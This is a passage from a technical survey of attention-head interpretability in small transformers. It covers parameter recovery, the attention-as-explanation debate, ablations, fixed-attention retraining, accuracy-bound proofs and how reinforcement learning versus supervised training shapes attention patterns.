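The method begins with sequences of length one, where the only attention weight is 1 and the output is $x \cdot v$. If the input is $e_j$, which has a 1 in coordinate $j$ and zeros elsewhere, the output is the $j$-th coordinate of $v$. The inputs $e_1, \dots, e_d$ therefore reveal all of $v$ in a model of width $d$.

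Sequences of length two reveal $W$. If the first vector is $u + e_j$ and the second is $e_j$, their scores differ by $u^\top W e_j$. A softmax over two scores depends only on their difference, through the function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, so the output is

$$y = v_j + \sigma(u^\top W e_j)\,(u \cdot v).$$

The only unknown here is $u^\top W e_j$. If $v_j = 1$, $u \cdot v = 2$ and the output is 2.5, then the attention weight on the first vector is 0.75 and the scores differ by $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. Each input of this kind gives one linear equation for column $j$ of $W$, and $d$ suitable choices of $u$ determine the column. A head of width 32 takes $32 + 32^2 = 1{,}056$ inputs in total. When the head dimension $r$ is much smaller than the width, a randomised method needs only on the order of $rd$ inputs.

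The attention head can still be recovered when a feed-forward layer follows it, if that layer has no constant terms and uses a ReLU. One can run the model on a sequence and on the same sequence with every sign reversed, then subtract the outputs. Reversing the signs leaves the attention scores unchanged, and the subtraction removes the nonlinearity because $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x) = x$. Recovering the feed-forward layer takes a separate algorithm, which Bhattamishra and colleagues assume is available.

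The proof depends on several conditions:

- The vector $v$ must not be zero. Otherwise the output is always zero, whatever the head attends to.
- The inputs can be any real vectors. Someone who can enter only tokens from a fixed vocabulary doesn't have this freedom, although a researcher who has the model can bypass the embedding table.
- The outputs must be exact. With small errors, the method still gives a close estimate, provided there is a known bound on the size of $W$ and the nonzero entries of $v$ are not too close to zero.
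- The head has no direct path around it. This is probably easy to fix. If the last vector is zero, a linear direct path adds nothing and both scores are zero, so the output for two vectors is half of $x_1 \cdot v$.

Even then, the method recovers only the product of the query and key matrices, since different pairs of matrices can have the same product.

With several heads, the parameters cannot in general be recovered from the model's outputs. Suppose two heads have the same $W$, and their value vectors are $\lambda b$ and $(1-\lambda)b$. Their outputs have the same sum for every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, so no input can reveal how that sum is divided between the heads. Bhattamishra and colleagues show that the parameters are unique, apart from the order of the heads, if each head operates in its own subspace and these subspaces are orthogonal. Ordinary training does not guarantee this,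 so using one head removes a real ambiguity.

Wen and colleagues found a different ambiguity. Recovery finds the parameters of one trained model, which whoever trained it already has. It implies that two heads with identical outputs on every possible sequence of vectors have the same $W$ and $v$. But training rewards a model only for its answers on the task's inputs, and often many sets of parameters give equally good answers there. For instance, two agents that sort three numbers can both be perfect although one uses an ordered attention row and the other always attends to the middle position. The method would recover each agent's head correctly and show that they differ.

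Training also lacks the carefully chosen inputs that make recovery easy. Bhattamishra and colleagues point out that learning a head from random examples is a non-convex problem, so gradient descent can reach different solutions depending on where it starts. Even with a matrix of exact parameters, someone still has to work out what computation it performs.

### Several explanations for one network

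Researchers were already debating in 2019 whether attention maps explain a model's predictions, mainly for models that classify text such as film reviews. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient of the output, and the change in the output when they removed the word. The weights correlated only weakly with these measures. Jain and Wallace also shuffled the weights, and searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged. They often found such weights, and argued that the original map could not be the explanation if a very different map would have given almost the same prediction.

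In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that this test separates the weights from the parameters that compute them. Jain and Wallace had also searched for new weights for each text separately, so no single model had to produce them all. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that such alternative weights performed less reliably than the learned ones.

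This objection doesn't apply to the bracket models. Each is a complete trained network that computes its own attention weights on every string, and networks with very different weights solve the task about equally well. But they don't prove that an attention map is always uninformative. Wen and colleagues defined an interpretable pattern as a stack-like one, and a head without that pattern could still do something a person can understand. The balance condition is an understandable account of what the head has to do.

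In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether a single trained network has only one valid explanation. They trained networks on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are true or false, and kept the networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation.

One common strategy is to find a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces its behaviour, and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues found several circuits that reproduced the behaviour, and several interpretations of the same circuit. Another strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for internal activity that matches it, meaning that changing the activity has the effects the algorithm predicts. They found that several algorithms passed this test, and that a single algorithm could match different parts of the network's activity.

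This problem affects causal tests as well as attention maps, because more than one explanation can pass the same test. However, the networks had no attention heads, and tiny networks may allow more coincidental matches than larger ones, so the result doesn't show how common the problem is in one-head transformers. Méloux and colleagues point to a framework that requires an explanation to meet several complementary criteria, which would at least reduce the number of candidates.

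### Checks for an attention map

A reader who comes across an attention map in a paper can check the following points, most of which take no new training runs:

- Find out whether the map shows scores or weights, and whether it comes from one input or an average over many. An average can show a pattern that the head never has on any single input.
- Look for the value vectors. The researcher should report how much the logits change when attention moves from one token to another.
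- Compare the head with the direct path. If the model gets the answer right with the head's output held constant, the map can't explain the answer.
- In any layer after the first, ask what information the attended position holds by then. It may come from a different token.
- Consider whether the pattern would look the same if the proposed explanation were false. A preference for closing brackets, for instance, appeared in a model that only had to copy its input.
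- Ask how many seeds produced the pattern, and whether it survives a change of learning rate or embedding. One attractive heatmap may be the best of forty.
- Check whether a model with equal attention weights can learn the task. If it can, the task does not require the pattern, though a particular model may still rely on it.
- Look for an intervention on the weights, with a prediction made in advance. Until someone has tried this, the map supports a hypothesis about the head and no more.

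## Testing whether attention does the work

The table lists five ways to test an interpretation of what a head computes, roughly from weakest to strongest. The order is only rough because the tests support different claims. For instance, retraining a model with uniform attention can show that a task doesn't require learned attention, but not how the original model performs the task.

| Test | Claim it can support | What it leaves open |
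|---|---|---|
| Remove part of a trained head | This network relies on the part, or can do without it | What the part computes |
| Overwrite the attention scores | A named change in attention causes a predicted change in the answer | Inputs nobody tried |
| Retrain with attention fixed to uniform | The task does or does not require learned attention | How the original network works |
| Replace attention with another layer | Attention does better than that particular alternative | Which difference between the layers matters |
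| Prove a bound on accuracy | The model is right on at least this share of all inputs, even if the unexplained parts do their worst | Whether another explanation would give an equally good bound |

### Removing part of a head

Gross and colleagues started from the interpretation that the head in their largest-of-four models attends to the largest number and copies it. To check how much of the query-key table this accounts for, they used singular value decomposition, which splits a table into a sum of simpler tables. Each entry in a simpler table is the product of a number for the query token, a number for the key token, and the table's overall size. Averaged over the 151 models, the largest size was about 7,800 and the next about 13.

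The largest piece matches the interpretation. The query's number is almost the same for all 64 tokens, while the key's number rises steadily and adds an average of 1.236 to the score per step. If the second piece is spread evenly over the table, it changes a typical score by only about 0.04.

The scores also contain a part that depends on a number's position in the list. It averages 0.31, which is small compared with 1.236 but could still matter, so Gross and colleagues removed it. Because they had already added the average position embedding to the token embeddings, removing the rest meant treating every number as if it stood at an average position. Mean accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993, a change much smaller than the differences between models, so the head's attention doesn't have to depend on the order of the list.

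A removal test is easiest to interpret when accuracy stays high, as it did here. If accuracy collapses, the network may have needed the removed part, or later computation may have failed because it received inputs unlike any in training. Removing the only head from a one-layer model is uninformative because no other part carries information from earlier positions, so accuracy has to collapse whatever the head computes.

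### Overwriting the scores

Removing a part can show that the network relies on it, but not what it computes. For that, a researcher needs a prediction about specific scores and answers. Take the list 38, 12, 41, 40. If the score rises by 1.236 per unit, the last position distributes its attention as follows:

| Number | 41 | 40 | 38 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score relative to 41 | 0 | −1.24 | −3.71 | −35.8 |
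| Exponential of the score | 1 | 0.291 | 0.025 | almost 0 |
| Attention weight | 0.760 | 0.221 | 0.019 | almost 0 |

The output-value circuit then copies the numbers in these proportions. A number that receives all of the attention raises its own logit by about 21.7 more than it raises the average other logit. The head therefore favours 41 by about 16.5 and 40 by about 4.8, a gap of 11.7. The entries of the direct path average about 2.5 in size, too little to close that gap.

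The same arithmetic predicts which lists are difficult. In 40, 40, 40, 41, the three copies of 40 together receive a weight of 0.466, against 0.534 for 41. The gap shrinks to about 1.5, which the direct path could reverse. Three copies of a number would receive the same total weight as one copy of the next number up if the score rose by $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ per unit, and the learned rise is only slightly steeper. Only 252 of the 16.8 million possible lists have this form, so a much steeper rise would have done little to reduce the training loss.

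One could test the mechanism by adding 40 to the score of 12 in the first list and leaving the rest of the network alone. The weight on 12 would rise from almost zero to 0.98, and the model should answer 12, the smallest number in the list. Adding 40 to all four scores should change nothing. Raising the score of a number like 3 might not make the model answer 3, because the head copies the smallest numbers less reliably. Gross and colleagues relied mainly on removal and proof instead. The largest-gap rule for the sorting agents makes equally specific predictions, but Bhalla and colleagues did not test them this way.

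A result on one list may not hold for others. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, extend observations about a single input to a bounded neighbourhood around it. They track the set of values the network's internal vectors could take under small perturbations, then derive guarantees about attention, such as that the same positions keep the most weight throughout. These guarantees apply only near the chosen input, so they can't establish what the head does across the whole task.

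### Retraining with fixed attention

Interventions on one network cannot show that every network needs the same mechanism. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, an early analysis of one-layer transformers attributed the multiplication in the Clock algorithm to attention and supported this with ablations. But Zhong and colleagues' networks solved the same kind of task with constant attention.

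The constant-attention networks had a feed-forward layer, and without it they could not have succeeded. If the attention weights are fixed and only the head and the direct path remain, the logit for answer $c$ is a sum of one term for each input:

$$\text{logit}_c(a,b) = f_c(a) + g_c(b)$$

For every pair of inputs, the logit of the correct answer $a+b$ has to exceed the logit of the next number, $a+b+1$, with both sums taken modulo 59. We can add up these 3,481 inequalities, one for each pair. For each $a$ and $c$, exactly one $b$ makes $c$ the correct answer, and exactly one makes it the next number. Each $f_c(a)$ therefore appears once on the left and once on the right, and by symmetry so does each $g_c(b)$. The two totals are equal, but the left one would have to be larger, so the inequalities cannot all hold.

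A one-layer, attention-only model can't solve modular addition with any fixed attention weights, but with a feed-forward layer, even constant weights are enough. A researcher who reports that a task does or doesn't require learned attention therefore has to specify the rest of the model. This also applies to the bracket models of Wen and colleagues.

Zhong and colleagues used two measurements to tell the Pizza algorithm from the Clock algorithm. The first compares how a logit responds to small changes in each of the two input embeddings. The responses should match under the Pizza algorithm, which adds the embeddings, and generally differ under the Clock algorithm, which multiplies them. The similarity was 99% in their example with constant attention and 33% in the one with standard attention. The second measures how little the correct answer's logit depends on the distance between the inputs,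 with 1 meaning no dependence. It was 0.17 with constant attention and 0.85 with standard attention.

The experiment with blended attention, which shifted networks from Pizza to Clock, changed the total attention weight as well as how attention was distributed across tokens. The constant matrix consists of ones, so with two tokens each row adds up to 2, while a softmax row adds up to 1. Later layers can probably compensate for this doubling, but a matrix of halves would have avoided it.

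The networks also had four heads, so the experiment doesn't isolate a single head. The main plots include only networks whose embeddings form circles, and just 34% of the one-layer networks with perfect accuracy met that condition. Learned attention didn't guarantee the Clock algorithm. After several tries, Zhong and colleagues found a network of width 1,024 with ordinary attention that fitted their definition of Pizza.

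Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that there is only one algorithm, but they found a small effect of learned attention. In networks with learned attention, the input to some feed-forward neurons includes a term that depends on the sum of $a$ and $b$, rather than on $a$ and $b$ separately. Constant attention cannot produce such a term before the feed-forward layer. They conclude that the head acts as a nonlinear layer too weak to supply this term to every neuron.

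They also applied the two measurements of Zhong and colleagues to their own networks. The groups with constant and learned attention differed clearly in how their logits responded to the two embeddings, and less in how much the logits depended on distance, but they overlapped on both measurements. The networks with learned attention were also trained with three times the learning rate and a penalty on large weights 25 times as strong, so some of the difference could come from these settings. Training both groups with the same settings, or showing that the result holds across a range of settings, would help separate the effect of attention from that of the settings.

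### Replacing attention with another layer

Fixing the weights stops the head from learning where to attend, but the head still averages information from several positions. A researcher can instead replace the head with another kind of layer, as Bramlage and Cortese (2020) did in *Attention or memory?* with agents that learned seven Atari games through PPO.

Bramlage and Cortese gave their agents a list of game features over four time steps instead of an image. In Pong, for example, the features included the positions of the ball and both paddles. They added irrelevant features and shuffled the list once at the start of each run. Their simplest attention agent had two attention layers with one head each. They compared it with a convolutional agent, whose units combine neighbouring entries of the list, and with a fully connected agent, whose units combine all entries with fixed weights. All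 the agents were similar in size.

With few irrelevant features, the single-head agent learned faster than the others and reached higher scores. With 32, the convolutional agent handled them better. An agent with four heads per layer learned more slowly, but its performance remained fairly stable even with 128 irrelevant features. Bramlage and Cortese's results therefore show the resistance to noise they emphasise only for the four-head agent.

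They suspected that attention had an advantage because it can relate any two entries in the list directly, however far apart they are, while convolution needs more than one layer to connect distant entries. To test this, they retrained the agents with all the relevant features next to each other. The convolutional agent improved, while the attention agent performed about as well as before. This is a useful control because it changes the distance between relevant features without changing the networks. However, they show results for this test only on Pong, with eight irrelevant features and 10 runs, and they don't specify how many heads the attention agent had.

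The attention agent's result was almost predictable from its design. An attention layer compares every entry with every other and can learn what each position in the list represents, so any fixed order should work about equally well. The same is true of a fully connected layer, so the control explains why shuffling hurt the convolutional agent but not any advantage attention had over the fully connected agent.

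What replaces attention can also determine the result. Zhong and colleagues trained some networks without attention and gave the feed-forward part either the sum of the two embeddings or both embeddings side by side. The two designs produced very different results. A researcher who compared attention with only one of them could have mistaken a peculiarity of that design for an effect of attention.

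In a second experiment, Bramlage and Cortese had agents navigate a maze in which the reward alternated between two places. Each agent saw only nearby cells and used attention over its last 32 observations as a memory. Agents with four heads per layer solved the maze, while those with one head earned only a small fraction of the possible score. When the researchers randomised every remembered observation that did not show a reward, a trained four-head agent failed completely. It had relied on information that the task did not strictly require, since an agent given enough training time could learn to act effectively despite the randomised observations, possibly by using the time since the last reward.

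### Proving a bound on accuracy

Every test so far depends on inputs or alternatives that a researcher chose, but a proof can cover all inputs. For the largest-of-four models, the simplest proof is to run each model on all 16.8 million lists, which Gross and colleagues call brute force. This gives the exact accuracy, which averages 0.9992, or about 13,000 wrong answers per model. But brute force requires no understanding of how the model works.

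A shorter proof has to skip most of the lists, and it needs an explanation of the model to justify doing so. Gross and colleagues describe such a proof as a worst-case ablation. An ordinary ablation might replace an unexplained part of the model with zero or with its average. A worst-case ablation instead uses whichever of the part's possible values does the most damage. If the answer is still right, none of those values can make it wrong.

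Their "cubic" proof, whose cost grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, checks only lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Take the list [12, 41, 5, 30], and suppose the model might answer 30. If 12 pushes the model towards that mistake more than 5 does, replacing 5 with another 12 can only make the mistake more likely. If 5 pushes harder, the same holds for replacing 12 with 5. So a model that answers 41 for both [12, 41, 12, 30] and [5, 41, 5, 30] can't answer 30 for the original list, and the same reasoning applies to every other wrong answer.

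This works because multiplying the difference between two logits by the softmax's denominator turns it into a sum with one term per number, as in the argument about the four-string task. The sum is largest when every replaceable number is the one with the largest term. The proof also assumes the worst possible order, which weakens the bound only slightly because the head hardly uses position. This leaves about 180,000 combinations to check, and Gross and colleagues reduce the computation further by calculating the model's tables in advance.

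The guaranteed accuracy is 0.953, but the model also answers some of the remaining 4.7% of lists correctly. To shorten the calculation, the proof counts a list as wrong whenever one of its simplified versions could be wrong.

The "sub-cubic" proofs avoid checking every combination of three numbers by using the finding that attention falls steeply as numbers get smaller. Gross and colleagues group the numbers that are well below the largest and assume the most harmful output-value effect found in the group. They also assume the most harmful direct path for any last number, instead of calculating it for the actual one.

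| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ (about 140 trillion) | 0.9992 | $2^{30}$ |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ (about 34 million) | 0.953 | $2^{14}$ |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ (about 2 million) | 0.702 | $2^{13}$ |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging step | $2^{21}$ (about 2 million) | 0.349 | $2^{13}$ |

The last column gives the number of values that a proof has to look up because the explanation doesn't supply them. Brute force treats the model as a table of 64 logits for each of 16.8 million lists, or about a billion values. The cubic proof needs little more than the entries of three 64-by-64 tables, one each for the query-key circuit, the output-value circuit and the direct path.

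The averaging step prevents the proof from combining worst cases that cannot occur together. Suppose one part of the safety margin is 5 when the largest number is 41 and −5 when it is 42, while another part is −5 for 41 and 5 for 42, give or take 0.1. The true total is never below −0.1, but adding the worst value of each part gives −10.1, because the first value comes from 42 and the second from 41. If we first move the second part's average for each largest number into the first part, the 5s cancel and the bound becomes −0.1. This step raises the guaranteed accuracy from 0.349 to 0.702 with about the same amount of computation.

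The bounds also measure how well an explanation fits. Some sub-cubic proofs treat the query-key table as if it were only its largest piece. For these proofs, Gross and colleagues found that the bounds were tighter in models where that piece was more dominant. In the version with the clearest trend, its dominance explained 41% of the variation in the bound. But across all 102 proof strategies, those that used more understanding of the model tended to give worse bounds, because they also compressed the model more. Comparing two explanations by their bounds is therefore fair only if their proofs take similar amounts of computation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the method as a test of both accuracy and simplicity.

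The cubic proof also works on longer lists, where brute force is infeasible. For models that pick the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about $2^{148}$ operations, roughly $2^{70}$ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed 88.4% accuracy on average. The actual accuracy, estimated from sampled lists, was 99.5%.

Gross and colleagues could not shorten one part of the calculation. They still had to multiply out the entire output-value table, which they attribute partly to not understanding how the head copies 64 numbers through only 32 dimensions. A 32-dimensional head can't reproduce a perfect 64-by-64 copying table, so the learned table must be an approximation whose errors rarely change the answer.

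### Why small errors compound

The query-key table is the product of four matrices: the embeddings, the query matrix, the key matrix and the embeddings again. Each of these also has one dominant piece and a small remainder. Keeping only the dominant pieces and calculating an upper limit on the combined effect of the remainders would save more computation. When Gross and colleagues tried this, the limit was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the resulting accuracy bound was useless.

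Random errors partly cancel when they add up, but we can't assume this in a worst-case proof. Suppose the remainders were matrices of random entries, each either +1 or −1. With a width of 32, every entry in the product of the four would be a sum of $32^3 = 32{,}768$ terms. About half of the terms would be negative, so the sum would typically have a size of about $\sqrt{32{,}768} \approx 181$. If we knew only that each entry has size 1, we would have to allow for all the terms having the same sign, which gives 32,768. The worst case is 181 times the typical one, and each further matrix of this width multiplies that ratio by $\sqrt{32}$, or about 5.7.

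Multiplying the actual matrices shows that the errors cancel, but it requires the computation the proof was meant to avoid. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel, other than that they have no particular structure. This would make the problem worse in deeper networks, where errors pass through more matrices. They suggest estimating the typical error instead of the worst one, although the result would no longer be a guarantee.

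Researchers have since written similar proofs for transformers trained on modular addition and other group operations. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that more detailed explanations gave better bounds there too, but that having to write each proof by hand is the main obstacle to larger models. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a solver, a program that can prove a logical statement or find a counterexample. For a small circuit, the solver can check whether each remaining connection is necessary under a specified ablation, or whether the circuit agrees with a simple program on every input in a stated range. The researchers tried to find suitable circuits in trained models but failed, so they built models that the solver could handle. Such models allow firmer claims about a circuit, but they are weaker evidence of what ordinary training produces.

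## Separating the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the architecture

Ablations and proofs can establish what a trained head does, but not why training produced that behaviour. Suppose an agent trained on rewards has an attention row that orders the numbers by size. The order could come from the rewards, from the particular lists the agent saw during training, or from the architecture and the task. In the last case, supervised training would produce it too. Bhalla and colleagues trained no supervised agents, so their results don't distinguish these explanations. The gradient shows how much reinforcement learning and supervised training have in common.

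### How training moves a head

Take a one-layer, attention-only model that answers at the last position. Let $v_j$ be the value vector from position $j$ after the output matrix, and $a_j$ the attention weight on that position, so the head's output is the mix $o = \sum_j a_j v_j$. Raising one score $s_j$ raises the weight on that position and lowers all the others, because the weights sum to one:

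$$\frac{\partial a_k}{\partial s_j} = \begin{cases} a_j(1-a_j) & k=j\\ -a_j a_k & k\neq j\end{cases}$$

Multiplying each change by its value vector and adding them up gives

$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial s_j} = a_j v_j - a_j\sum_k a_k v_k = a_j\,(v_j - o).$$

A higher score therefore moves the output towards $v_j$, in proportion to the weight that position already has.

Training acts on the probability of an answer, so one more step is needed. Let $u_c$ be the output vector for answer $c$, and $\bar u$ the average of all output vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities. Then

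$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(c)}{\partial s_j} = a_j\,(u_c - \bar u)\cdot(v_j - o).$$

To make answer $c$ more likely, training raises the attention scores of positions whose values favour $c$ more than the current attention-weighted average does, and lowers the rest.

In the earlier example, tokens A and B have attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and at full attention they would raise the logit of "yes" over "no" by 0.5 and 4. Together they raise it by 1.2, so "yes" has a probability of 0.77 if nothing else affects the answer. If the correct answer is "yes", the gradient is about +0.13 for the score of B and −0.13 for the score of A, so attention shifts toward B.

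If B had a weight of only 0.001, its gradient would be about a hundred times smaller, although B would be just as useful. A head that gives a useful token little weight is therefore slow to learn to attend to it. The gradient also vanishes when the head attends to a single position, because then $v_j = o$. It vanishes too when all the value vectors are the same, so the query and key matrices can't learn anything useful until the values differ.

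The model computes the scores from embeddings and matrices that all inputs share, rather than storing each score as a parameter, so a training update that changes one score in one list also changes scores in other lists.

### The same term with different weights

In supervised training, each input $x$ has a correct answer $y$, and the total push on a score is

$$\sum_{(x,y)} a_j\,(u_y - \bar u)\cdot(v_j - o).$$

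With policy gradient, the agent picks an action $c_t$ at step $t$, and the estimated advantage $\hat A_t$ multiplies the same term:

$$\sum_{t} \hat A_t\; a_j\,(u_{c_t} - \bar u)\cdot(v_j - o).$$

If "yes" turned out badly in the example, with an advantage of −0.5, attention would shift from B to A, half as strongly as before. No separate mechanism connects rewards to attention, so any difference between the two methods must come from the actions in the sum, their weights, or the states in which the agent took them.

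Reinforcement learning and supervised training can differ very little. Suppose every correct action receives an immediate reward of 1, and let $\Pi$ be the total probability that the agent gives to correct actions in some state. On average, policy gradient follows $\nabla \Pi$. Supervised training that accepts any correct action minimises $-\log \Pi$, so it follows $\nabla \Pi / \Pi$. In that state, both methods update the head in exactly the same direction. The supervised update is ten times as large when $\Pi$ is 0.1 and nearly the same size when $\Pi$ is close to 1, so supervised training gives more weight to states where the model is still wrong.

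When rewards are delayed, a perfect sorting agent earns the same return whichever out-of-order pair it swaps first, but an agent that is still learning earns more from swaps that lead to lists it can already finish sorting. The advantage is then higher for some correct swaps than for others, which could leave a lasting preference in the attention head.

Reinforcement learning and supervised training also expose the model to different lists. A perfect agent needs 7.5 swaps on average to sort six numbers, and it makes exactly one of them on a list with a single inversion, where only two consecutive numbers are out of order, as in 124356. These lists make up about 13% of those it acts on, but only 5 of the 720 possible orderings, or 0.7%. They require the agent to distinguish between close values, such as 3 and 4. An agent trained on rewards is therefore trained on these lists about 19 times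 as often as a supervised model trained on random lists. That alone could make its attention row more orderly.

### What PPO adds

PPO changes this gradient in three ways, the first of which is clipping. At the start of each round, the new and old policies are identical, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, at this point, unclipped PPO has the same gradient as plain policy gradient. Later in the round, the clipped objective can become flat for some actions, which then drop out of the gradient sum and no longer affect the scores.

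The gradient of the entropy bonus with respect to the scores contains the same factor, $a_j(v_j - o)$. When several swaps are correct, the bonus favours giving them equal probability, which neither the reward nor the loss $-\log\Pi$ requires.

The shared critic is the most likely of the three to affect what the head learns. If the critic predicts the value of a state as $V = w \cdot o$ plus terms that don't depend on the head, then

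$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial s_j} = a_j\, w\cdot(v_j - o),$$

and each error in the prediction moves attention towards whatever would have made the prediction better. In the sorting task the critic has to estimate how far a list is from being sorted. An ordered attention row is useful for exactly that. Suppose the weights on the numbers 1 to 4 are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the value vectors encode position. The head's output then contains the weighted average position, which is 3.0 for 1234, 2.5 for 2413 and 2.0 for 4321. These lists have zero, three and six inversions. The ordered row in the agents of Bhalla and colleagues might therefore have developed partly because the critic needed it. The embeddings are shared too, so the critic can also influence how the model represents the numbers. Training the critic as a separate network would test this.

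### One planning task, three training methods

Wang and colleagues compared supervised learning, policy gradient and Q-learning on the same one-layer, one-head transformer, which has a width of 120 and a feed-forward layer. The model has to find a path through a random graph of 100 nodes, in which an edge leads from one node to another with probability 0.15. Each node is a token. The model receives the start and the target, then outputs the path one node at a time. For a path from 7 to 30, the full sequence might be 7, 30, 7, 52, 18, 30 and an end marker.

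All the models began with supervised training on random paths, ten for each of about 20% of the connected pairs. From this base model, some continued supervised training on the same paths, while the others generated their own paths between the same pairs and learned from rewards. The test used pairs that had appeared in neither stage.

If the next node depends only on the target and the current node, the optimum of supervised training is a model that gives each next node a probability equal to its frequency in the training data for that target and current node. The loss doesn't constrain the model's predictions for combinations of target and current node that never occurred in the data. On a second graph, built from the 73 ways to arrange four blocks, the supervised model failed to learn some rare edges properly even though every edge had appeared in training. Models trained with either kind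 of reinforcement learning represented the edges better.

For policy gradient, a valid path earned a reward of 1 and any other path 0. Wang and colleagues prove that the loss is then identical to the supervised loss on the model's own correct paths. The data differ, however, because an improving model finds correct paths that the original training set lacked. In the experiment, test accuracy fell steadily with further supervised training and rose with policy gradient. A useful further control would be to train a fresh copy of the base model on the correct paths saved from the policy-gradient run. If it did equally well, the paths alone would explain the gain.

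Policy gradient reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs, but the model's paths became less varied. Wang and colleagues counted the distinct correct paths in 100 attempts at the same pair, and by the end of training there was only one. Test accuracy also began to fall as variety disappeared. Sampling noise causes this loss of variety. Once every path is correct, the average update to the logits is zero, but a path that happens to come up often in one batch becomes more likely in the next. Wang and colleagues prove that, on average, this noise never brings the model closer to a uniform distribution over the valid nodes.

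A penalty for moving away from the base model preserved variety but lowered training accuracy. This drift should be weaker under PPO with an accurate critic, because equally good paths would all have an advantage near zero. The proof doesn't cover that case, so it doesn't directly apply to the sorting agents.

Q-learning trains the model to predict the total future reward of each action, and Wang and colleagues used the logits as these predictions. When they rewarded only complete valid paths, the logits lost the information about the graph and accuracy fell to nearly zero. They then rewarded the model for reaching the target and penalised each step along an edge that does not exist. With this reward, Q-learning matched policy gradient on the training pairs, did much better on the test pairs, and still produced varied paths. In theory, the logit of every valid next node converges to 1, so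 none is preferred.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of the algorithm, because the rewards also differed. The successful Q-learning model received a signal about every edge it used, while the policy-gradient model received one only about whether the whole path was valid. When both used the whole-path reward, policy gradient worked and Q-learning failed. Q-learning also converged more slowly in another experiment, where reinforcement learning included pairs new to the base model.

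The attention results are easier to compare because Wang and colleagues measured all the models on the same paths. During supervised training, the average weight on the target node rose quickly to a peak and then declined slowly, though it remained the largest. During policy gradient and Q-learning it kept rising, and under Q-learning it ended above 95%. Reinforcement learning therefore strengthened a pattern the head had already learned in the supervised stage.

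It is also doubtful that the sharper attention caused the better planning. Wang and colleagues ran Q-learning with attention fixed entirely on the target, and the logits of valid next nodes still rose to the top. In a simplified linear version of the model, they worked out what the other parts learn:

$$\text{logit}(k) = M[\text{current}, k] + V[\text{target}, k]$$

Here $M$ comes from the feed-forward layer and $V$ from the head's value matrix. Apart from constants that cancel, $M$ records whether an edge leads from the current node to $k$, and $V$ records whether the target can be reached from $k$. The improvement can therefore come from changes to $M$ and $V$ while the attention pattern stays the same.

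### Learning from a check on the final answer

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, designed a model in which only attention can learn. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the model's final answer. The model receives a starting state and a list of $L$ operations, and must apply them in order. It earns a reward of 1 if the final state is correct and 0 otherwise. A fixed feed-forward layer can already apply any single operation, so the attention head only has to find the right operation at each step. The head's scores all start at zero.

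The task treats all operations alike, so the scores take just two values throughout training: $q$ for the operation needed next and $r$ for every other one. The weight on the right operation is

$$a = \frac{e^{q}}{e^{q} + (L-1)\,e^{r}}.$$

With a gap of 3 between $q$ and $r$, this is 0.83 for a list of 5 operations and 0.31 for a list of 45. The same scores therefore work much better on short problems.

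The reward makes the difference larger, because every step has to succeed. Let $\Delta$ be the model's probability for the correct next state minus its probability for an unrelated one. Under conditions that Huang and colleagues specify, the expected reward is close to $\Delta^L$, apart from lucky guesses, and the push on $q$ is proportional to

$$\Delta^{L}\,(1-\Delta).$$

If $\Delta$ were 0.9 at both lengths, $\Delta^L$ would be 0.59 for 5 steps and less than 0.01 for 45. The change in $r$ is small by comparison, so almost all the learning is an increase in one number, $q$.

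This predicts that the model learns short problems before long ones, even when every batch mixes them. Training on short problems raises $q$, which all lengths share, so longer problems gradually become learnable. If each length is only a few times the one before, progress is smooth because the longer problems start to contribute while the shorter ones are still improving. If the gap is large, the factor $1-\Delta$ for the short problems has almost vanished before the long ones produce a usable signal, and training stalls on a long plateau before a rapid rise.

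Huang and colleagues tested this with 96 states. When trained on problems of a single length, the model learned those with 5 steps but made little progress on those with 15 or 45. Training on a mixture of all three lengths let it progress from one to the next. With a mixture of 5 and 35 steps, the reward for the longer problems stayed near zero until the end of training, so the experiment shows the predicted plateau but not the jump. The order of operations also didn't matter in the experiment, although the proofs assume that it does. In language models that learned to multiply numbers, shorter multiplications also improved first, and wide gaps in length again led to plateaus.

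Huang and colleagues also analysed supervised training in which the model is given the correct state after each step. A model trained this way can learn problems that are too long for reinforcement learning to begin making progress on, and its head ends up with the same pattern, with almost all of its weight on the right operation. For this task, the training method determines whether and how fast the model learns the mechanism, but the mechanism is the same under both methods.

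The two models still differ in more than whether they learn from rewards or right answers, because the supervised model gets feedback at every step and the other only at the end. A reward after each correct step might remove much of the difference in their results. Learning short problems before long ones is also weak evidence for an effect of reinforcement learning. Attention is more diluted in long lists under any training method, so supervised models may also master short problems first. A plateau whose length depends on the gaps between problem lengths would be more specific evidence for learning from final rewards.

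### Sudden changes without rewards

During training, attention can change abruptly or pass through stages even in models that never receive rewards. Seeing this in a reinforcement learning agent is therefore not enough to connect the change with the moment when the agent discovers how to earn rewards.

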